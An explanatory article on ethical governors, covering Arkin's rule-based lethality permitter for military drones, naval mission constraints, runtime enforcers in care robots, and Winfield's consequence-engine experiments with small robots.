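# Ethical governors: combining coded moral constraints with statistical prediction in automated systems

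## What an ethical governor is

An ethical governor is a component of an automated system that checks each action the system proposes against coded moral or legal constraints, then permits, changes or blocks the action. Engineers first developed the design for military robots. Versions now exist, mostly as research prototypes, for care robots, robot arms and assistants built on language models.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian example, a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre keep to a strict diet and exercise plan. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends to the robot. Suppose a patient asks for food in the middle of the afternoon, and the robot's planner proposes to refuse. A separate piece of software, the enforcer,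 then applies a rule for requests made outside mealtimes. The robot must explain why the patient cannot eat now, unless their glucose is low, in which case it must give them an approved snack and inform the nurse. The refusal stands if the glucose reading is normal, but if it is low, the enforcer sends the robot new tasks that override its plan.

The answer depends on a rule, which people wrote and anyone can read and argue with, and on a glucose level estimated from a sensor on somebody's wrist. Most of the disagreement about ethical governors is about either the rules or the estimates.

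The term "ethical governor" comes from James Watt's steam engine governor, which used a pair of weighted balls that spun with the engine. As the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and reduced the flow of steam, keeping the engine's speed within set bounds. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, borrowed the word for a component that sits between a military robot's control software and its weapons and keeps the robot within ethical bounds. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, credit him with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor for robots.

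Like Watt's governor, an ethical governor limits a machine but does not run it. But the comparison is weaker when it comes to measurement. Watt's governor responded directly to the engine speed it limited, while an ethical governor has to rely on other software to estimate who is a civilian or what harm is excessive, because no part of a robot responds to these directly.

### Machine ethics and Moor's types of agent

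Ethical governors belong to machine ethics, the field concerned with how automated systems themselves can behave ethically. Winfield and colleagues distinguish it from the larger branch of AI ethics, which covers how the people who develop, make and operate these systems ought to behave. Under the working definition, a machine is ethical if it follows one or more ethical rules in deciding how to act.

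The field takes much of its vocabulary from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, which are anything whose actions have ethical consequences, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. His examples are the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, and the cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about many kinds of situation, apply general principles to it, and work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

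It is not obvious where a governor falls in this scheme, though the label matters little to whether the governor works. A cash machine also checks a proposed withdrawal against the balance and the daily limit and blocks it if it exceeds either, and nobody thinks of that as moral reasoning. The care robot's enforcer has a somewhat better claim, because its designers matched every rule to the principles it serves or sacrifices. Refusing food outside mealtimes, for example, counts as avoiding harm while sacrificing some of the patient's dignity and autonomy, and the low-glucose exception gives some of both back. But the designers did that weighing beforehand, and the enforcer only looks up the result. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Winfield and colleagues reviewed the five experimental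 demonstrations of ethical robots they could find, called all five certainly implicit and "arguably" explicit, and noted that the distinction remains controversial.

### The common loop

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, compared the main systems that researchers had actually built. The vocabularies differ a good deal, but the designs share roughly the same sequence:

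1. **Proposal.** The underlying system puts forward an action, or several candidates.
2. **Evidence.** Software converts sensor readings and other information into statements or scores that a rule can use.
3. **Constraints.** The governor applies its coded constraints to that evidence. A prohibition forbids an action and an obligation requires one.
4. **Verdict.** The governor permits the action, changes it or blocks it.
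5. **Report.** The result goes back to the planning software, to a human, or to both, so that one of them can find another course.

The evidence step requires designers to make choices. The care robot's rules mention a room that is "too warm", which a machine cannot evaluate until someone gives it a number. De Sanctis and colleagues chose 26 degrees Celsius. Arkin's governor needs statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". In other designs, the robot gets its evidence by simulating what would happen if it took each action, and the governor compares the results. Dennis and Fisher noticed that the published case studies for several of these systems concentrated on the reasoning, and either kept the evidence step very simple or had an "oracle" supply the facts in the right form. A successful demonstration of that sort is evidence that the rules and logic work, but provides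 hardly any evidence that the estimates are accurate.

A governor can do more than approve or reject an action. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes GRACE, a governor design intended for AI agents of almost any kind. One module works out which types of action are permissible, and another, the Guard, checks the specific action the agent has picked. In the paper's running example, a therapy chatbot decides to report that a patient is at risk of self-harm and proposes to dial a number. Reporting is permissible, but the Guard may still reject the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service, and send the decision back to the agent. The design can also pass along the reasons for a constraint, so that the agent has some way of learning why an action was not permitted.

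A governor that enforces obligations must do more than veto actions, because it has to introduce any required action that the underlying system did not propose. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, a chapter that discusses the engineering alongside Martha Wells's *Murderbot* novels, Slocombe and Dennis (2021) describe a progression from modules that only allow or forbid actions to ones that suggest their own, or force the underlying system to widen its search when every option is bad. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that governors judge single actions or short plans. It proposes a running total of how far a system's behaviour has strayed, on the view that acceptability depends on the whole course of conduct.

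### Why keep the check separate

A governor is one of several ways to make a machine behave ethically. It is separate from the main decision process and can veto that process's choices. Slocombe and Dennis contrast it with systems that apply ethical reasoning to every decision. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, for example, have a robot choose all its actions with a logic of obligation and permission. Michael and Susan Anderson treat even a robot's decision to recharge its battery as an ethical choice. Such systems have no governor because the main process is supposed to be ethical already.

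Developers can also teach a model ethical norms during training, by rewarding or correcting it until its behaviour is acceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of the model's answers steer its training, while Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to guide the corrections. The norms are then stored in the model's learned parameters, so an inspector cannot point to the line of code that forbids a given act.

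The main argument for separation is that the governor can stay simple, predictable and small enough to inspect, however complex the system that picks good actions becomes. Jahn and colleagues object that most current designs "flatten" the pursuit of goals and the observance of norms into a single decision function. As a result, they argue, nobody can see the grounds for a decision, the norms tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, the people affected have nothing definite to contest, and anyone who wants to verify the norms must verify the entire system.

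This argument seems right but incomplete, because separation also has drawbacks. Slocombe and Dennis, drawing on earlier work by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, warn that a single module that is easy to analyse is also a single point of failure and an obvious target for hackers. A simple governor also relies on other parts of the system to supply accurate information about the situation. And the distinction between governors and alternatives is less clear than the argument implies. Slocombe and Dennis list the Andersons' work as an alternative to governors, but Dennis and Fisher had found something close to the governor's two stages, evidence and then judgement, in the Andersons' GenEth system.

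### Two ways to fail

A governor that runs as designed can still go wrong because a rule is missing or wrong, or because the estimate of the facts is wrong.

De Sanctis and colleagues count their robot as being in an ethically acceptable state when none of its rules calls for a correction, assuming the set of rules is complete. They say it can end up in an unacceptable state it cannot leave if it has no rules, if its rules leave something out, or if it does not carry out what the rules require. In their scenario, the robot watches patients through a camera to count their repetitions, but none of its nine rules limits how long it may keep any footage. *Coverage* measures this sort of gap. It is the share of truly impermissible actions that some coded constraint would forbid if all the facts were known, so better sensors do not improve it.

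The other basic failure, which that list of three omits, is a wrong glucose reading. Suppose the watch shows a normal level while the patient is close to hypoglycaemia. The rule is sound and the enforcer applies it correctly, but the robot refuses sugar to someone who urgently needs it and explains why. This is a *missed violation*, or in statistical terms a false negative, in which the governor lets through an impermissible action. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, or false positive, in which the governor blocks a permissible action. This would happen if the watch wrongly showed low glucose and the governor replaced a proper refusal with a snack that the diet did not call for.

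A robot-arm prototype gives an idea of how common such errors can be. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Their governor turns the model's output into a risk score and applies a simple rule. If the score is below a set value, the arm carries out the task, and otherwise it moves to a safe pose. On descriptions held back from training, the model passed about a third of the unacceptable actions (419) as acceptable and flagged a little over a fifth of the acceptable ones (324). These errors arise before the governor applies its rule. They are mistakes about written sentences rather than about a moving arm, so they shouldn't be read as the error rate of a working robot.

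Estimates usually come with a degree of confidence, so designers have to set a *certainty threshold*, the level of confidence an estimate must reach before the governor treats it as a fact. Whether a higher threshold is more cautious depends on how the rule uses the fact. An armed robot that must be 99% sure a person is a combatant before it may fire will hold back more often, but a care robot that must be 99% sure a patient's glucose is low before it may depart from the diet will refuse food to more of the people who need it.

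### Terms from the laws of war

Because the design began with weapons, much of the discussion borrows terms from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. *Distinction*, which Arkin calls *discrimination*, is the rule that attacks may be aimed only at combatants and military objectives. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to this law, traces the rule to Articles 48 and 52 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and adds that it binds all states as customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also includes civilians among lawful targets while they take a direct part in hostilities.

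*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state it as a ban on attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A governor that applies this rule must predict both the harm and the advantage and have some way to weigh them against each other, whereas distinction requires it to estimate a present fact, namely who or what the target is.

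*Rules of engagement* are orders that set out when force may or must be used in a particular mission. They can forbid attacks that the general law would allow.

### Four views

People who work on these systems, or object to them, fall roughly into four camps. Arkin gives priority to coded rules that people have already settled, such as the laws of war, and his governor suppresses any action they forbid. Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol rely primarily on prediction. Their robot simulates the outcome of each action and rules out the ones that end badly for people.

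Others doubt that anyone can write enough rules in advance, and would have machines learn norms from judged cases or from data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the choice between written and learned rules, and acknowledges that written rules can give a machine only a reduced form of an abstract guideline, with one fixed interpretation even where context might call for another. The fourth camp holds that people should not leave such decisions to a governor at all.

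## The view that coded law should come first

Arkin's approach has a practical advantage over most of machine ethics because its rules are already written. States have agreed on the laws of war, and commanders turn them into rules of engagement for each mission. An engineer can take both as given and work on getting a machine to obey them. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that what these rules require and forbid is clear enough to express in fairly simple logic. They expect health care and more intimate relationships between people and robots to need something deeper.

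The US Army Research Office began funding Arkin's work in 2006. According to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, the three-year grant was worth $300,000, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, and he called the idea "a hard sell". His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the goal as an artificial "conscience" that might let robots act more humanely than people do under stress. The project also surveyed roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or western European man in his twenties or thirties, so these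 figures are a poor guide to general opinion.

### Why a robot might do better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them. He thinks these robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and much of his article is about how badly human soldiers behave.

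His main evidence is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Nearly a third of those with ethics training had still faced situations in which they did not know how to respond.

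Arkin's central point is that robots need not protect themselves. A soldier who waits to be sure of a target may be killed, but a commander can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold fire when it is unsure of the target. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and that designers can avoid this in a machine. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources in the time available. Robots that serve alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' violations, and their presence alone might prevent some.

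Self-protection also matters legally, because soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that a robot does not need that excuse, and that an ethical robot must put civilian lives above its own existence. They concede that nothing guarantees anyone would build it that way.

The Army's figures are good evidence that many soldiers fall short of the law, but they can't show that a robot would do better. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes anger, revenge and pleasure in killing, which would not carry over to a machine, but it also includes unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy, which would. An unclear order is as much a problem for a governor as for a soldier, and an enemy without a uniform is hard to pick out with a camera too.

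The case therefore assumes that machines will be able to identify targets accurately, and measure how uncertain they are, despite the confusion of battle. Arkin has always stated this assumption openly. In their 2012 overview, Arkin and colleagues described this ability as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They believed that machines could ultimately outperform people at it, given faster processing, a wider range of sensors and networks that pool many views of the battlefield. The architecture is best read as a plan for acting on reliable identifications once somebody can supply them. Among other objections, Arkin's critics doubt that anyone will be able to do so.

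### Inside the 2009 prototype

By 2009, Arkin and two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had built a governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. Each of its constraints is a short record, with some fields for the machine and others for people. This one covers cultural landmarks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
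| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field classifies the constraint, for example under discrimination or military necessity, so that the software can apply constraints in a sensible order. The interpreter does not use the descriptions, which are there to let an operator read why the governor blocked something.

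The last two rows do not quite match. The description bars attacks on cultural property itself, while the logical form blocks a strike on any identified target near such property. The coded rule is therefore stricter than the description, and it depends on a maximum distance for "near", which the description does not give.

Constraints that encode the laws of war apply to every mission, so the design keeps them in long-term memory, where any change needs "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement for the current operation go into short-term memory. This division seems sensible, because commanders often have to change mission orders but should find it hard to change the legal constraints.

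When the drone's control software proposes to fire, an *evidence generator* turns the proposal, sensor data, and information about the target and the geography of the mission into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". It posts the statements on a shared store, the *blackboard*, and recomputes them for every new proposal. The *constraint interpreter*, a logic program written in Lisp, fetches the active constraints from both memories and tests them against the statements. If the constraints allow a strike, the *collateral damage estimator* searches for an acceptable way to carry it out. The *lethality permitter* sits between the control software and the weapons. When a proposal fails a test, the permitter replaces it with a non-lethal action, which in the prototype is to continue the mission.

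The blackboard holds plain statements, but they come from uncertain perception. The design depends on perception software to give each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty, τ, for each class, and λ must reach it.

### The order of the tests

The governor considers a strike only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It then applies four tests in order:

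1. The robot must have identified the target with sufficient certainty.
2. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the strike.
3. At least one active obligation must be true, meaning that the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target.
4. Only then does the governor compute proportionality, by looking for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within limits.

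With D for sufficient identification, F for the prohibitions, O for the obligations and P for proportionality, the governor permits a strike only if

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

The response to a failed test depends on why it failed. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner. If some other prohibition applies, the governor reports which one. If the identification is too uncertain, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.

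The third test requires an obligation to fire, which is unusual because most people would expect a weapon to need only permission. Arkin and colleagues argue that permission is not enough, and that a robot should kill only when its mission requires it. The robot therefore holds fire by default, and does not shoot without a written order that covers the target.

The default gives much less protection against gaps in the prohibitions. One of the team's simulations used the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which applies to any enemy convoy in the mission area. If a protected site next to the convoy is missing from the coded prohibitions, or the sensors fail to detect it, none of the first three tests will stop the strike.

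The proportionality test draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, a soldier may cause civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer's principle of *double intention* adds that the soldier must also try to reduce them. The prototype implements this requirement as a search. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon for the target and considers the release positions that would destroy it. It rejects any position that breaks a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital, and estimates the "carnage" from the rest, counting casualties and damage to buildings. If even the least harmful position would cause too much carnage for a target of that importance, the estimator tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons remain, there is no strike.

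The limit on damage comes from a table that sets five levels of military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against four levels of collateral damage:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
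| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The team called these values purely hypothetical, so we shouldn't read much into levels 3 and 4 being identical. But any such table has to settle how much collateral damage to permit at its highest level. This one permits high collateral damage at level 5, so proportionality no longer limits the strike and only the prohibitions remain. The limits on a strike therefore depend on who may rate a target a 5. An error in estimating the damage can also move a strike from one column to the next.

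The search also protects civilians less than double intention seems to require. It stops at the first weapon with a tolerable release position, so it minimises the harm from that weapon only. If the most powerful weapon falls within the table's limits, the search never reaches a weaker one that might have killed no civilians.

### Two simulated strikes

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. The targets were of fairly low priority (level 2), for which the table allowed at most low collateral damage.

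In the first scenario, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral inside a kill zone, an area where the mission's orders allow attacks. The control software proposes to fire. The evidence generator reports that the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The simulation counts the cemetery as a landmark, so the landmark prohibition applies. The lethality permitter suppresses the attack, the planning software receives the reason, and the system does not begin selecting a weapon.

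This scenario is based on a real event. Arkin and colleagues note that, according to a September 2006 Associated Press report, the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The example is a slightly odd choice for a project about outdoing human soldiers, because the humans held fire.

In the second, harder scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy's own position, and the order to engage convoys creates the required obligation, so the governor moves on to checking proportionality. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers medical facilities, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then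 selects a position for a GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. According to the team, no release position could have eliminated the risk to civilians. The table allows low collateral damage in this case, so the governor permits the strike.

A smaller weapon might have spared the taxi. The team's invented figures gave the GBU-12 an effectiveness of 90% against a small convoy and a civilian casualty radius of 2,000 feet. The Hellfire had an effectiveness of 20% and a radius of 20 feet. Once the search had found an acceptable position for the bomb, it did not go on to try the missile. A commander might still choose the bomb, since a missile that usually fails could mean repeated attacks. That choice depends on how much danger to civilians a more reliable strike is worth, but in the prototype the order of the search determines which weapon is used.

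Two cases like these show that the components work together, that a written prohibition can stop an attack the control software would otherwise make, and that the search can find a less harmful way of carrying out a strike. They do not show how often the governor would be right. The designers chose both cases, and the simulation supplied the facts, as in some of the case studies that Dennis and Fisher reviewed. Arkin's argument depends on a comparison with soldiers, but no soldiers faced the same cases. Arkin and colleagues describe the research as a proof of concept and say that its constraints will not necessarily capture everything a battlefield requires.

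### The ethical adaptor

A separate component of the architecture, the *ethical adaptor*, takes weapons away from a robot when its strikes do more harm than the governor predicted. Arkin and colleagues call the quantity the adaptor tracks "guilt", and they make clear that the word refers to a number, not to anything the robot feels.

After each strike, the robot compares the casualties and the damage to civilian property with its own forecast. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt goes up by

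Guilt = a(β − θ)

Here θ is a guilt threshold for the individual robot, and a is a scaling factor that falls as military necessity rises, from 1 (low) to 0.75 (medium) to 0.5 (high). β, the severity of what happened, is a weighted sum. Each civilian casualty counts for 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed count for 50 per unit, and excess damage to buildings for 25. Any friendly casualty produces maximum guilt.

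In the worked example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot's sensors show a badly damaged civilian building. The calculation leaves θ out, and gives

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. This passes the cut-off for the heaviest bombs, so the adaptor disables them and the robot continues with Hellfire missiles. Its second strike also kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables all the remaining weapons. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again unless an operator overrides the adaptor or a review after the mission clears it. Guilt never falls during a mission.

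The numbers are placeholders, as Arkin and colleagues say repeatedly, but the two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest come from the robot's misjudgment. If the robot had predicted both deaths correctly and the governor had permitted the strike, guilt would have risen only if an operator complained. By the same reasoning, the deaths in the taxi would add no guilt.

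"Guilt" is therefore closer to a measure of forecasting error than to remorse. Forecasting error may be the right thing for a safety device to respond to, because nobody should rely on the proportionality calculations of a robot that keeps underestimating harm. But the device responds only after people have died, and only if someone counts the dead accurately. Arkin and colleagues also planned for the review after each mission to produce new prohibitions, but had not built that part.

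### The responsibility advisor

A third component, the *responsibility advisor*, operates mainly before the mission. It is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues have specific, named people accept responsibility in advance, and in some detail.

The operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training, and the system verifies these details. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a superior has approved. The advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time, with news stories about relevant cases, and the operator has to accept each obligation before going on. The advisor then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility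 for the mission, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

The advisor also manages overrides. One operator can stop a permitted strike immediately. Forcing a strike that the governor forbids requires two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, and the operator must first acknowledge each constraint that the strike would violate. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forced strikes and suggest that it may be wise to leave the option out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". If designers include it, the prohibitions are no longer absolute, but it should be clear who decided to break them.

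In the only reported test, which was small, an experimenter played a naive user on two missions, the cemetery case and one based on footage of an Apache helicopter whose pilot is instructed to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times. The team had yet to find out whether reading the rules changes what operators do. Operators may click through a list of obligations and accept them without understanding them.

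### Constraints in the mission plan

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), of the Naval Postgraduate School, also start from existing law and military orders, but they leave the moral decisions to people. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, they would have people write the constraints into the mission orders, check the orders before launch and authorise any lethal force. "Algorithms cannot replace human responsibility", they write, and they consider general AI reasoning too unpredictable for the highest level of control.

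A mission in this system is a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, meaning that continuing would break a constraint, and the orders specify what comes next in each case. In one example mission, an underwater vehicle searches an area. If the search succeeds, the vehicle takes an environmental sample there. If the search fails, the vehicle searches a second area, and if the search would break a constraint, it goes to meet another vehicle. One constraint requires the vehicle to stay either 1,000 metres away from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

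The group kept the charts simple on purpose. In the 1990s, they controlled a robot submarine called Phoenix with a richer kind of logic, modelled on human reasoning, and realised that nobody can in general prove such missions correct. They also found that charts with a limited number of states could express every mission they wanted. For the next submarine, Aries, they checked every possible outcome and confirmed that the missions did what they intended. They added ethical constraints only in the 2010s, when they began planning for larger and more powerful robots.

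*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a more formal check based on an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary of missions, goals, vehicles and constraints and the logical relations between them. Software can use the ontology to prove before launch that the vehicle is capable of each goal and that no path through the mission violates a constraint. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the aim is for commanders to be confident that distant systems will follow their orders and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

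Brutzman and colleagues worked through four naval missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, confronting pirates, and responding to a decoy. In the decoy case, which they consider the most ethically challenging, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's electronic signals. A swarm of robots that reacts immediately will attack the ship, which is a war crime. The group's orders require a human to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force first, which gives them a chance to notice the deception. A coded prohibition on attacking hospital ships would not help by itself, because the robots have identified the ship as a warship. The human might also be fooled, but can at least ask why a warship is where the hospital ship should be.

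In both approaches, people review the rules before launch. The approaches differ mainly at the moment of attack, when Arkin's governor clears each strike without human approval and the naval system waits for a person to approve it. Waiting takes time and requires a working link to a commander, which an enemy will try to cut. Brutzman and colleagues propose secure messaging to protect the link, but a robot that gets no answer has to hold fire, even if the attack would have been lawful and urgent.

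Both approaches still need accurate perception. The naval proofs cover the mission plan but not the conditions by which a robot would detect that it is about to violate a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach.

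## The view that machines should predict outcomes before acting

A governor like Arkin's can block only what somebody thought to prohibit. Robots that work among people will meet situations their designers never considered because, as *Moral competency in autonomous agents* argues, nobody can imagine every use people will find for a robot in every context. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues propose that, before acting, the robot simulate what each available action would do to itself and to the people nearby, and choose based on the results.

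Winfield's usual example is a pedestrian about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who intervenes has to be kind, but also has to predict what will happen if nobody does. Almost any rulebook for a mobile robot would forbid collisions with people, but here a collision might be the only way to prevent the fall. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls that he thought moral machines were impossible until 2014. He changed his mind partly because roboticists could already predict consequences with the simulators they use to test robot software. The remaining step was to build a simulator into the robot.

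### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their design a *consequence engine*. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and adjusts the controller's choice of action. Its central part is an *internal model*, a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, which includes a copy of the robot's own control software. A tracking system first sets everything in the model to its current position. The engine then simulates the robot carrying out each candidate action in turn while people nearby continue on their way, and records how they and the robot end up.

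An evaluator turns each simulated result into two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). When every candidate has its scores, a separate layer of logic applies the ethical rule and sends recommendations to the controller. With four possible actions, the pavement case looks like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
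|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here only one action, moving ahead and to the right, scores below 10 for the person, so the robot takes it and the two collide. Winfield and his colleagues noticed that the rule closely matches the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

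That is the whole rule, and the robot's behaviour depends mostly on prediction. The rule mentions neither holes nor pavements, so it would also cover a staircase or a reversing van if the simulator could represent them. But the scores also involve some ethical judgement, because somebody decided that a low-speed collision is a 4. If they had scored it at 10, the person would have counted as equally safe whatever the robot did, and the robot would have stayed out of the way. A harm that has no score, such as a loss of privacy, does not count. The design replaces a list of forbidden situations with a list of harms, which is probably much shorter but can still have gaps.

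The rule is a simple form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that this view suits a machine because a machine can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. This seems overstated for duties, since Arkin's prohibitions are duties of a sort and were running in software by 2009. In their overview of machine ethics, Winfield and colleagues quote a moral philosopher who was more modest about the robot. She wrote that most moral theories give consequences some weight, so the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", which is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

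### One robot to save, then two

The team tested the consequence engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, the A-robot (for Asimov), had the engine, and another, the H-robot, stood in for a human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and the H-robot could not detect it. The team gave the A-robot the hole's location, and an overhead tracking system supplied each robot's position. The simulator ran on a laptop because the A-robot's own computer was too small.

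The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started a new round every half-second, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement per round. The team simulated ten seconds for each action, which allowed about 30 actions. To score so many, they replaced the table with a formula. Each action earned points for bringing the A-robot nearer to its goal and, when the simulation showed another robot in danger, a larger number of points for moving towards that robot. The A-robot took the action with the highest total. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later rebuilt the engine so that they could formally verify its choices. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), they point out that such a sum can still work like a veto if the weights are suitable, but they used a strict order of priority in their own version.

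In the first trial, the A-robot was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, an H-robot drove straight for the hole. The A-robot left its route and drove into the H-robot's path. In every run, this set off the H-robot's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole, and the A-robot then went on to its own goal.

For the third trial, the team added a second H-robot, the same distance from the hole as the first, and gave the A-robot no rule for choosing between them. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the same experiments, gives the results of the 33 runs:

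| Robots saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the runs where the A-robot saved neither H-robot, it had enough time to save one. The videos showed it starting towards one and almost immediately turning towards the other, which Winfield calls "dithering".

When both H-robots were in about equal danger, a small change could make the engine switch its recommendation from one to the other, because it began each round from the current positions and kept no record of what it had recommended half a second earlier. The successful runs depended partly on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the A-robot was well on its way before the engine detected the second.

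The predictions were good enough to save a single robot every time, so better predictions would not obviously have helped. The design lacked a rule for ties and a way of keeping to a decision. The team could have added a tie-break but chose not to, because they thought ethicists should decide whom a robot saves first. That is reasonable when the choice is between a child and an adult, but less so for two identical robots, where almost any choice is better than none. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then stick to the choice.

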